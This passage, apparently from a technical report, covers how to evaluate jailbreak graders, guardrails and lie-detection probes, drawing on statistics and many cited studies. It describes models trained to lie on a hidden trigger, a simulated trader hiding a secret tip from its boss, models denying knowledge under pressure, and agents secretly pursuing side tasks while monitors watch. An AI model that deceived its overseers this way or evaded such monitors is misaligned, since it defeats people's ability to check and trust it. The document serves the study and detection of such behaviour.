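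The reference can also be wrong. Volunteers graded about 100 answers from each model and, after weighting, judged 27% and 28% of them compliant. The reference labeled only 16.5% and 14.9% of the same answers compliant. These samples are small (worth about 59 and 33 independent answers), but they suggest that the reference also undercounts, so the smallest graders may be even further from the truth than the table implies. People also confirmed fewer than half of the answers that the reference had labeled evasive. Some of that disagreement is about the rules, such as whether a model that is asked how to steal card data and instead explains how to protect it has refused or evaded. Counting such answers as evasions raised the share of answers that did not count as refusals by 8.9 points.

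Bin Safi didn't test graders trained specifically for safety, or instructions with only two classes, so the twentyfold gap may not appear in every setup. Model size alone doesn't explain the gap, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger model in the same family. The gap persisted with four times as many answers, with the same three graders failing in the same way on two further sets of 900.

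### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If a team knows how often its judge is wrong, it can allow for the mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for a developer who wants to certify that a model's failure rate is below some tolerance a. People and the judge label the same small set of answers, and comparing their labels gives the judge's recall t and false positive rate f. The judge then labels a much larger set alone.

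If the true failure rate were exactly a, the judge would flag a share a′ = f + (t − f) × a of the answers. To certify the model with at most about a 5% chance of passing one that fails too often, the share it flags must fall below a stricter cutoff:

cutoff = a′ − 1.645 × √[a′(1 − a′)/N + a² × t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × f(1 − f)/n₀]

N is the number of answers that only the judge labelled, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-labelled set. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error. The other two account for the error in estimating t and f from a small human-labelled set.

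Suppose the tolerance is 15% and people label 200 answers, of which 20 are failures. The judge flags 16 of the 20 failures and 9 of the other 180 answers, so t is 80%, f is 5% and a′ is 16.25%. With 10,000 further answers, the cutoff is 13.0%. With a million, it would rise only to 13.1%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. If the team knew t and f exactly, the cutoff with 10,000 answers would be 15.6%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of power from having to estimate t and f the oracle gap. Closing it takes more human labels or some prior knowledge of the judge.

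Adding the judged answers can be worse than using the human labels alone. If the true failure rate is 10%, then by these formulas the team has about a 61% chance of certifying the model with the judged answers, and about 66% with only the 200 human labels. A judge with 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate would raise the chance to about 99%. The team should therefore measure its judge's error rates before paying for ten thousand verdicts.

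Feng and colleagues tested the method on two collections of toxic comments and one of chatbot answers, and the results broadly matched the theory. Prediction-powered inference, a rival method, usually had more statistical power. It uses the judge's labels to reduce the variance of the estimate from human labels, without modelling the judge's mistakes. Feng and colleagues accept the lower power because developers can use their method to work out what kind of judge would be good enough.

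The method has three limits that matter for safety classifiers. First, it relies on a normal approximation, which breaks down for rare failures. Second, at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 200 human labels would usually contain no failures, so it couldn't be used to estimate the judge's recall. Third, the method treats human labels as the truth, so any labeling mistakes carry over into the certificate.

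The third limit is that the human-labelled answers must resemble the rest. In Bin Safi's study, Qwen3-8B, acting as the judge, recognised 8 of 10 compliant answers to jailbreaks that open with worked examples, but only 53 of 152 across all attack styles. A team that calibrated this judge only on the first kind of attack would estimate its recall at 80% when it was 35% overall, and might certify an unsafe model.

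Kaplan argues that a judge's constant biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Llama-3.1-8B has such a blind spot. It labeled none of 900 Gemma answers as compliant, so it might do the same for a version of Gemma that complied twice as often.

### Why nobody can label strategic deception with confidence

People can read an answer and decide whether it contains instructions for stealing card data. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that deception is harder to label because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Readers often can't determine either from the text alone.

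A false statement can be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to play before, not because it wants its owner to believe something. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, and it probably has no plan for what Alice should believe. To tell a strategy from a reflex, researchers must change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes too, such as whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical.

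Role-play causes a second difficulty. Assistants are usually trained to be honest, so researchers often use fictional scenes to make them lie. In one scene from MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret agent who must tell the President whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a reassuring lie, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if narrating a novel. Under MASK's rules, this would count as dishonest. But when Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The model may have been playing a part without trying to deceive anyone, like an actor who says false lines on stage.

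Prompts may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief, its statement "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. When Gemini was instead playing a character from MASK, it almost always went back to calling itself Gemini after the message "You can stop roleplaying now".

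Observers usually infer an animal's beliefs from its actions, because they can guess what it wants. They are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, and in a plain conversation its only actions are the words it produces.

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around this and find each useful but insufficient:

- Researchers can look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. They still have to establish the belief, and decide whether role-play counts.
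- They can take labels from the model's written reasoning. This works for current models that state their intent to deceive, but it labels any unspoken deception as honest. A detector could then score well just by recognising talk of deceiving.
- They can train a model to hold a known belief and then to lie about it. Checking whether the training implanted the belief is the original problem again.
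- They can study deception that arises by itself when models carry out tasks. Actions say more about beliefs than words do, but real tasks also offer more innocent explanations.
- They can hope that detectors built on simple lies also work on strategic ones. That may turn out to be true, but nobody can test it without examples of strategic deception.

If this argument is right, a high score doesn't yet show that a deception detector works on the kind of deception that worries people most, though it may.

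### What Liars' Bench counts as a lie

The largest attempt to supply the missing examples is Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and others published in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven datasets. Four openly available models wrote the answers. An answer is a lie if the model asserts something it believes to be false, and its belief is whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This is the first of the five ways around the problem.

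Both that paper and Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, explain how researchers obtained the lies:

| Dataset | How the lie arises |
|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model must convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Instructed deception | Instructions tell the model to deceive |
| Insider trading | A simulated trader can hide from its boss that it used a secret tip |
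| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a dangerous question that it normally answers correctly |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question, although earlier tests showed that it knows |
| Gender-Secret | A specially trained model knows the user's gender and denies it |
| Soft-Trigger | A specially trained model answers falsely when a trigger appears |

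The definition separates lies from ignorance, and anyone can repeat the check. But most of Smith and colleagues' doubts apply to particular rows. Soft-Trigger resembles the model that misleads Alice, the simulated trader is playing a role, and the convincing game inspired the experiment in which Gemini seemed to believe it was Qwen. In an early version of the harm-pressure data, Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so on purpose. Kretschmar and others have since toned down those prompts.

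### Detectors that pass one test and fail another

Most of the detectors in these tests are probes, like those Fomin used for malicious prompts. Researchers usually train them on answers written under instructions to be honest or to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested one such probe on ten deception datasets. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The scores below are AUROCs, and a score under 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

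| Test | Model | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 0.984 on the convincing game | 0.374 on MASK's known facts |
| Moustafa and colleagues | Mistral Small 24B | 0.84 on the convincing game | 0.13 on the harm-pressure knowledge report |
| Kumar | Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 on instructed false answers | 0.147 on contradicted beliefs from MASK |

A team that had only the convincing game, however many examples of it, would have approved the first probe.

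The activations may still contain the necessary information despite the low scores. When Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe on half of the knowledge-report data, it scored 0.95 on the other half. But a probe can reach such a score by learning something peculiar to the dataset. Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of the 139 lies by Llama 3.3 70B in that dataset are denials of knowledge, so checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916. They then compared only answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these answers, their detectors based on deceptive and honest characters did no better on Llama than random directions in the activations. A detector that compared questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer still separated the lies from the honest answers on Llama, but it failed on one of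 the other three models.

Many of the "deceptive" examples in Kumar's training data are mislabeled. They are answers given under an instruction to lie, but in 29% to 41% of them the model answered correctly anyway. A perfect lie detector would give those examples the same scores as honest ones, so its AUROC against these labels would be only about 0.80 to 0.86. A much higher score suggests that a detector is picking up something other than lying. The probes scored at least 0.998 and did equally well whether or not the model had actually lied, so they were probably detecting the instruction.

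von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested role-play directly. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as the ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This gave 8,916 answers, which the first author checked by hand. Most earlier probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But the true answers all came with the assistant's prompt and the false ones with a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

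The researchers therefore placed both answers after the character's prompt. The score of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and another probe's score fell from 0.862 to 0.438. One reason may be that the probes respond partly to whether an answer follows instructions. In a further test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the researchers ran the probes on either "(13)", which is true but breaks the bracket instruction, or "[11]", which is false but follows it. Nearly all the earlier probes ranked the false answers as more truthful. A new probe, trained on examples in which following instructions required a false answer, scored 0.976 on the role-play test.

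Whether the older probes failed depends on which answers are labelled as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the ordinary assistant believes, because users receive the same false information whatever the model's reason. By that definition, a model that openly plays a flat-earther is lying when it says the Earth is flat. Someone looking for strategic deception might want a detector to ignore those answers, and would count a probe that doesn't flag them as a success.

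The same ambiguity limits Liars' Bench. It is good evidence against any claim that a probe detects lies in general, because the probes fail on several kinds of lie that share one definition. The larger collections add variety, but they don't resolve the objection for strategic deception, because a detector's results on reflexes and role-play don't show whether it would catch a scheming model.

Checking what models believe might help more than collecting extra answers. Al Zami and colleagues report that Cooney and others (2026) examined models trained to lie and found that many did not hold the belief they were supposed to deny. Cooney and others then built models whose beliefs they had verified. Detectors that use activations or word probabilities did much worse on these models, but a language model that read the written reasoning still did well. The new models also differ from the old ones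 in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

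## When is the next label or hour better spent on the classifier?

Once a team has new attacks with labels it trusts, it can either test the classifier on them or train it on them. An invented example compares the two uses on a single scale.

### A test and a repair on one scale

Suppose a detector is either good, with 95% recall, or poor, with 75%. Deploying a good one is worth +2, in whatever unit the team prefers. Deploying a poor one is worth −10, because people will rely on a guardrail that misses a quarter of attacks. Withholding the detector is worth 0. If p is the probability that it is good, deploying it has an expected value of

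2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

This is positive only if p is above 83.3%. A team that is 70% sure would lose 1.6 on average by deploying, so it withholds the detector.

Suppose the team then tests the detector on 50 new attacks and deploys it only if it misses at most five. A good detector passes 96.2% of the time and a poor one only 0.7%, so the expected value becomes

0.7 × 0.962 × 2 − 0.3 × 0.007 × 10 ≈ 1.33

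Without the test the team would have had 0, so the test is worth 1.33. Knowing the truth for certain would be worth 1.4.

The team could spend the same money on engineering work instead. If the work raises the probability that the detector is good from 70% to 80%, deploying still loses 0.4 on average, so the team still withholds the detector and gains nothing from the work. If the work raises the probability to 90%, deploying is worth 0.8 on average, which is less than the gain from the test.

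Improving the detector is worth more than testing it if the detector is probably poor. At a 10% starting probability that the detector is good, the test is worth only about 0.13, because it will usually confirm what the team already suspects. A pass mark of four misses suits such a low probability better and raises the test's value to 0.16. Even a test that removed all doubt would be worth only 0.2, while work that lifts the probability to 90% is again worth 0.8.

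| Probability that the detector is good | Best choice without a test | Value of the 50-attack test | Value of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Withhold (0) | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 70% | Withhold (0) | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| 80% | Withhold (0) | 1.53 | 1.60 |
| 90% | Deploy (0.80) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 99% | Deploy (1.88) | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The test is most useful near 83%, where the decision is closest. Below about 3.5% or above 99.2%, it doesn't help, because the team would make the same choice whether the detector passed or failed.

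A team can also improve the classifier and then test it. Raising the probability from 70% to 80% has no value by itself, but it increases the value of testing afterwards from 1.33 to 1.53. If the team is going to test anyway, each ten-point increase in the probability adds about 0.2.

These comparisons assume that the test and the engineering take the same amount of time. If labelling 50 attacks takes a day and the engineering takes a month, the team should subtract the value of the time each takes from its benefit, which makes the test look even better.

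The example also allows only two kinds of detector, which are easy to tell apart. If a poor detector had 85% recall and the loss from deploying it were still 10, the same test at a starting probability of 70% would be worth about 0.7, or 0.9 with a stricter pass mark of three misses. Real detectors can have any recall in between, and many will be close to the break-even level for deployment.

The most questionable assumption is that the team knows how much the work will help. A team that believes it has reached 90% when the right figure is 75% expects to gain 0.8 by deploying but loses 1.0 on average. Fomin's seven repairs were largely unsuccessful, which suggests that such mistakes are easy to make.

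### What more testing was worth for a medical model

Medical statisticians do this calculation with real data. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024) applied it to models that predict a patient's risk in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*. They measure a model's usefulness by its net benefit, the share of patients it rightly selects for treatment minus a penalty for those it selects wrongly. The penalty depends on the risk threshold for treatment. A doctor who treats everyone whose risk is above 2% accepts 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment counts as 1/49 of a necessary one.

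The example is a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its developers had fitted it to 17,796 patients outside the United States, and the existing US evidence came from 500 patients, of whom 43 had died. At the 2% threshold, using the model looked better than treating everyone, but this was uncertain. Removing all doubt would have been worth 0.00125 units of net benefit per decision. Over about 800,000 heart attacks a year, that equals correctly identifying another 1,004 patients who will die.

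A study of 1,000 more patients would be worth 806 of those 1,004, and going beyond about 4,000 patients would add little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, even perfect knowledge was worth nothing, because further evidence had practically no chance of changing the decision to use the model.

The same arithmetic could apply to a guardrail, with blocked attacks as the benefit and blocked ordinary messages as the penalty. Heavy traffic makes a test more valuable because one decision then affects more messages. It also makes a better classifier more valuable in the same proportion, so it is a reason to spend more in total, not to prefer testing.

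Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider only the value of validating a finished model. They suggest that later work extend the method to development, where it could help decide whether to keep improving a model or move on to validation.

### A better classifier needs a smaller test

Work on the classifier can also save test labels. Suppose a customer wants evidence that the detector's recall is above 85%. The usual power formula gives the number of new attacks the team needs for an 80% chance of showing this in a one-sided test at the 5% level:

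| True recall | Margin above 85% | New attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 1 point | about 7,700 |
| 87% | 2 points | about 1,900 |
| 90% | 5 points | about 280 |
| 92% | 7 points | about 135 |
| 95% | 10 points | about 60 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of attacks the test needs. These figures use a normal approximation, which works well even in the last row. With 60 attacks and up to four misses allowed, an exact calculation gives a detector with 95% recall an 82% chance of passing and one with 85% recall a 4% chance.

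Raising recall from 87% to 90% reduces the number of test attacks needed by about 1,600. If the improvement takes fewer labels than that, it reduces the total labeling required, even without counting the attacks the better classifier will stop. Raising recall from 90% to 95% saves only about 220 more test attacks, and going from 95% to 97% saves fewer than 25.

If true recall is 85% or lower, no properly run test of any size is likely to succeed. The detector in the running example caught 36 of 40 attacks. If the team considered every recall equally likely before that test, there is a 24% probability that true recall is below 85%. The table's 80% chance of success for a new test with 280 attacks applies only if true recall is 90%. Averaged over all plausible values of recall, the chance is only about even.

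### One budget for training and testing

*Towards Minimizing the Annotation Cost of Certified Text Classification* (Bagdouri, Webber and colleagues, 2013) examines what happens when training and test labels come from the same budget. Its main example is electronic discovery, in which lawyers search large document collections for evidence they must give the other side. A classifier does much of the sorting, and a court may want proof that it works. An attorney charging $400 to $800 an hour may have to label both the training and test documents, so each label used for training leaves one fewer for testing.

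Their procedure has three steps. The team trains the classifier by any method it likes until it decides to stop. It then chooses the size of the test, draws that many fresh documents at random and labels them. Finally, it runs the test once, and the classifier passes or fails. Because nobody looks at the test documents before training ends, nothing during training can invalidate the test.

The total number of labels needed for training and testing follows a U shape as training continues. At first the classifier is below the required standard, so no test is large enough to show that it passes. When it barely exceeds the standard, it needs a very large test. For a while after that, each additional training label reduces the number of test labels needed by more than one, so the total falls. Eventually the classifier stops improving much, and each additional training label raises the total by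 almost one.

Suppose the detector from the table above has a recall of 87% after 1,000 training attacks, 90% after 1,500 and 95% after 5,000. Adding the test attacks gives totals of about 2,900, 1,780 and 5,060. Stopping at 1,500 training attacks therefore takes the fewest attacks in total, even though its test is more than four times as large as the test after 5,000.

A real team has to estimate this curve as it goes. Bagdouri and colleagues used cross-validation on the training documents to estimate how good the classifier was, then simulated tests of different sizes to find the smallest test the classifier should pass 93% of the time. They tried this on 804,414 Reuters news stories, using 29 topics that each covered between 3% and 47% of the stories. To pass, a classifier had to reach 90% of the best F1 that a single training run had achieved on that topic. They added training documents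 20 at a time, with a total budget of 10,000 labels.

The simplest policy was to stop training as soon as the predicted total fell within the budget. In 29.48% of the 580 runs, the predicted total never did. In the other runs, the classifier was tested and passed only 79.46% of the time instead of the planned 93%. By these percentages, 84 of 409 classifiers failed, compared with about 29 at the planned rate.

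### How checking too often spoils the plan

The shortfall came from repeated checking. The policy re-estimated the classifier's quality after every 20 documents, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An overestimate makes the required test look too small, so the total is more likely to fit the budget and training is more likely to end. The classifier that gets tested is therefore often worse than its estimate.

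Bagdouri and colleagues also checked the size calculation separately. When they based it on random samples that no stopping rule had selected, between 93% and 94% of the simulated tests succeeded, as planned. On average, cross-validation underestimated F1 on small training sets and was about right by 3,000 documents, so systematic overestimation doesn't explain the shortfall either.

In this experiment, repeated checking made classifiers fail more often than planned, but it didn't make a pass less trustworthy. Checking the final test set itself after every round of training and stopping at the first good score does more damage, because that score is too high on average. *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues, 2013) describes this effect. Some legal software encourages the practice by plotting the test score as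 the training set grows.

Repeated testing can quickly raise the chance of a false alarm. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) gives an example in which a test at the 5% level was applied to pairs of samples with no difference between them. After 20 rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm was above 60%, close to the 64% expected from 20 independent tests (1 − 0.95²⁰).

Some testing methods remain valid when results are checked more than once. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) recommends group sequential testing, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among several planned checks. With five evenly spaced checks, Stuart Pocock's version requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one instead of 0.05. According to the survey *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), anytime-valid methods allow a check after every result, though how much testing they save depends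 on how difficult the decision is.

These methods let a team stop early when it is testing one finished classifier. They don't by themselves solve the problem in the Reuters experiment, where the classifier changed between looks. In that case, the simplest protection is to plan a somewhat larger test than the latest estimate suggests.

### Could better timing save 40%?

Bagdouri and colleagues compare the simple policy with two that use hindsight, and conclude that it leaves room to save about 40% of the labels. The first hindsight policy stops where the predicted total number of labels is lowest. It saves 43.21% of the labels, but its classifiers fail the test 27.14% of the time, because the lowest prediction is often low by chance. The second considers only the points from which the classifier actually passes, stops at the one that needs the fewest labels, and saves 38.08%.

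Both policies require knowing how the rest of the training will turn out, so no real team could follow either one. The 40% is therefore only an estimate of what perfect timing could save. It also leaves out the runs that never came within the budget.

Waiting a while after the total first falls within the budget is a realistic alternative. A delay of 25 to 50 further rounds, or 500 to 1,000 training documents, gave the lowest average total, and longer delays raised the pass rate to about the planned 93%. But waiting also made runs more likely to miss their chance to finish within the budget. The difficult runs dropped out of the average this way, so the savings from waiting are probably smaller than they look.

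The experiment used older classifiers to sort news by topic, so its percentages may not apply to guardrails. But the U shape depends only on the learning curve flattening and the required test set shrinking as the margin grows, and both are common.

### Adapting a model or certifying its threshold

*Adapt or Calibrate?*, a more recent paper, directly compares the two uses of labels. Five openly available models answer questions about medical images, and a probe estimates how likely each answer is to be right. A hospital would accept without review any answer that scores above a threshold, and wants 95% confidence that at most 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. The paper measures the share of answers the hospital could accept under that guarantee.

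The probe comes from everyday photographs, so it has never seen a medical image. The hospital can use all its labelled questions to set the threshold for the existing probe, or use half of them to train a new probe and the other half to set the new probe's threshold. The table gives the results for one type of probe on SLAKE, a collection of questions about X-rays and other scans:

| Model | 500 labels, all on the threshold | 500 labels, half on training | 1,000 labels, all on the threshold | 1,000 labels, half on training |
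|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One threshold for all five | 0.0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

With 500 labels, leaving the existing probe alone was the right choice for Qwen3-VL-8B but would have been a bad mistake for InternVL3.5-14B. The Qwen model's probe already worked well, and training a replacement used half the labels, which left too few to certify it. With 1,000 labels, training was the better choice for every model that could get a guarantee. Results for a second type of probe were less consistent. For Gemma-3-27B with 1,000 labels, leaving that probe alone allowed 49.6% of answers, while retraining it allowed only 35.8%.

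An even split of labels between training the classifier and setting the threshold is not always best. With 500 labels and one threshold for all five models, using only a quarter of the labels for training raised the result from 9.8% to 14.5%. With 1,000 labels, the even split did better than either uneven one. On pathology questions, using labels only for the threshold produced no guarantee with up to 2,500 labels, while an even split of 2,500 labels allowed 11.4% of answers.

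The labels used to set thresholds improved reliability. When the threshold was the loosest one that kept errors below 20% on the labelled questions, errors on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases. With a threshold that included a proper safety margin, this happened in 1 of 210 cases.

The figures in the table are averages over five random selections of labels, and in some selections a model got no guarantee. The selections of 1,000 overlap heavily because there were only 1,047 questions. The new questions concern the same scans as the labelled ones, but the advantage of training remained large when the guarantee covered unfamiliar scans (30.6% against 0%, with one threshold for all five models). A language model decided which answers were correct.

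A safety team would also want a separate test set to measure the finished system's performance, and would probably want far fewer than 20% of accepted answers to be wrong. With one threshold for all five models, no even split of the labels could guarantee that at most 10% of accepted answers would be wrong.

### When more training data keeps helping

Working on the classifier makes most sense when training labels are cheap and performance is still rising. For example, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a training set for lie detection called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), with 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half the transcripts contain a statement that the model should be able to identify as false because something earlier in the conversation contradicts it.

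This definition makes labelling easy. About three quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with an extra question added at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and a yes or no answer. The way each transcript was put together determines whether that answer is a lie. When another language model checked the labels, it judged 0.74% of them wrong. The approach avoids the questions about intent that Smith and colleagues raised without answering them.

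Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on between 3,000 and 152,980 transcripts to see whether more data helped. They tested the probes on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, in which an agent does a harmless task while secretly pursuing a second one. On the three largest models, performance was still rising when they used the full training set. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's visible actions.

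The extra transcripts all came from the same 28 families. Adding examples from the same sources soon stops improving a test corpus, but here it kept improving the classifier. The experiment doesn't show whether new families would have helped more.

The classifier's design mattered as well as the data. With the full training set, the best designs scored 0.98 on the largest Kimi model and the simplest scored 0.89. On the other two large models, the four designs scored within 0.05 of one another.

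The evidence for a narrow lead over other monitors is weaker than the evidence that training data helped. The 700 test episodes came from only 14 scenarios, and the reported error bars come from resampling episodes, which doesn't account for differences between scenarios. If results within a scenario were correlated at 0.1, the episodes could be worth at most 140 independent ones. Changing the wording of the question put to the model also changed the AUROC by up to 0.06 on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, which is six times the lead over the best text monitor.

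The lead on the largest Qwen model was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the suspicious steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. But the researchers set these thresholds on the test data, and they warn that false alarms may be a problem in real use.

The probes also did well on most of eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, where Cooney and others had found earlier probes ineffective. AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 on five models, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and 0.63 on the last. However, simply comparing how likely the model was to admit or deny lying did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe. The test also left out the less clear cases, because it kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's written reasoning and honest denials that the monitor did not flag.

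This is good evidence that a team with a cheap source of training labels can gain a lot by using it. The evidence also depended on a test from outside the training data.

### Conditions that favour each choice

Working on the classifier is better if the detector almost certainly falls short of the requirement, because it will fail the test. It is also better if the detector exceeds the requirement by only a point or two, because the test will then need thousands of labels. The case is stronger when the team knows why the detector misses attacks. If it misses attacks in foreign languages because nobody trained it on any, the engineers should fix that before they buy 280 new attacks for a final test.

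A learning curve can help with less obvious cases. The team can train the detector on a quarter, a half and all of its training data, then compare the three versions on attacks from sources that none of them has seen. If recall is still rising, it is reasonable to collect more training data. If the curve is flat, another thousand training labels will probably improve recall very little, and the team should look for new kinds of data or a different design.

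Testing is the better use of the next label or hour if the detector may well be good enough but a mistake would be serious, as in the example with a 70% probability. Testing also makes sense if the detector probably exceeds the requirement by a wide margin, because a test with 60 attacks may then be enough. The Qwen result is a reason not to retrain a strong classifier with a few hundred labels when the same labels could set its threshold properly.

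The planned test must be large enough to affect the decision, and a team can sometimes check whether it is before labelling anything. In a retrospective analysis of 108 model comparisons, *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) found that labelling 10% of the available examples could not have settled any of them, and that 20% was too little for 96. A team whose planned test is too small should enlarge it or use the labels for training.

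If neither choice is clearly better, a team should draw its next examples at random and keep them out of training until it decides. It can train on them later, but it can't get a clean test from examples it has already trained on. The draw should be random because, as *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* points out, developers often choose training examples that the current model is unsure about, so error rates measured on those examples come out too high.

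## How can a corpus be grown so that each example counts?

If the team decides to use its next few hundred labels for testing, it should begin with the claim it wants to make, because the claim determines which examples it needs. The claim must be specific to guide that choice, for example "At this threshold, the detector catches at least 85% of injections in emails and raises at most one false alarm per thousand ordinary emails." To support this claim, the team needs about 60 independent injected emails if true recall is 95%. By the rule of three, it also needs at least 3,000 ordinary emails.

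The team can then list the kinds of attack, languages and channels that the claim covers, and count its sources for each. Another hundred examples from a familiar source would add little, but even ten may be revealing where the team has no source. Fomin's probe, for example, caught only 43% of an unfamiliar dataset.

### Attacks that separate good detectors from poor ones

Some attacks are also more informative than others. Kaur's per-trial discrimination, κ, measures this for red-teaming:

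κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

q₁ is the chance that a test finds harm in an unsafe system, and q₀ is the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. κ is the number of bits of evidence from one test that finds no harm. With rates of 90% and 10%, κ is 3.17 bits, as in Kaur's red-teaming campaign, which gave as much evidence as thousands of ordinary prompts. Evidence from independent repeats adds up, so two such campaigns that find no harm shift the odds more than tenfold, and three shift them more than a hundredfold. If both rates are 90%, κ is zero.

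The same reasoning can rank attacks for a detector's corpus. The rates here are invented:

| Attack | Good detector catches it | Poor detector catches it | Evidence from one catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 99% | 98% | 0.015 bits |
| Less familiar | 95% | 75% | 0.34 bits |
| Hard | 90% | 30% | 1.58 bits |

Catching one hard attack is more informative than catching a hundred familiar ones. To find hard attacks, the team can run candidates through one detector known to be weak and another known to be strong. According to Kaur, almost no laboratory reports how often its red-teaming succeeds against a model known to be capable of the harm. The success rate against an acceptable system is harder to establish, because someone must first show that the system is acceptable.

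The number of trials is easy to exaggerate. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred prompts and adapts each to the last answer has run one trial. A second trial must use a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

Recall on deliberately hard attacks is also a poor guide to recall on ordinary ones, so the team should report the two separately. It should not choose hard attacks by finding ones its current detector misses, because that would make any rival detector look better by comparison.

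### What synthetic examples can add

A language model can quickly fill gaps in a corpus. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that divides a topic such as self-harm into three levels of subtopics. For each branch, it searches for published research and extracts the groups of people and countries concerned. A language model then writes questions from those people's point of view.

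The questions do expose failures. One chat model gave unsafe answers to 9.9% of NodeSyn's self-harm questions, compared with 1.9% of those in a human-written set. Including the finest level of subtopics raised the average failure rate on self-harm from 13.8% to 16.5% across four models. A team could use such a list of subtopics to find gaps in its own corpus, even without using the questions.

The results for guardrails are harder to interpret. One guardrail passed 56% of NodeSyn's self-harm questions but only 14% of the human-written ones, which Rashid and colleagues present as evidence of a serious weakness. But this counts every question the guardrail passed as an error. The instructions for the final step are to write questions that reflect each group's concerns, with no requirement that they be harmful. A nurse's question about how to judge the severity of an injury is on topic, and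 a guardrail should pass it. Human reviewers checked that the questions were relevant to self-harm, but that doesn't show that a guardrail should block them.

The ratings of the chat models' answers are uncertain as well. When people checked 700 of the automated grader's ratings, they found 60 errors, an error rate of 8.6%, which is almost as high as the 9.9% failure rate. The grader could also mark an answer as risky for leaving out sources of help, which an ordinary guardrail isn't built to detect.

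Synthetic questions are therefore better for finding weaknesses than for measuring how common those weaknesses are. A person should decide whether the classifier ought to flag each question before the team adds it to the corpus. The team should also consider that all the questions from one generator may count as a single source, even if they cover many subtopics.

### Ordinary traffic needs very few labels

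Measuring false alarms on a service's own traffic takes little reading. Suppose the detector flags 30 of 10,000 randomly chosen messages, and a reviewer finds that 10 of the 30 are attacks. The other 20 are false alarms, so the false positive rate is about 0.2%. Nobody has to read the remaining 9,970, because only flagged messages can be false alarms. A few of the unread messages may be missed attacks, but removing those from the count of harmless messages would hardly change the rate.

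Anthropic's researchers could estimate mistaken refusals without labelling any conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran their classifiers on 5,000 randomly sampled conversations from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Requests for help with chemical weapons are so rare in ordinary traffic that nearly all the extra refusals must have been mistakes.

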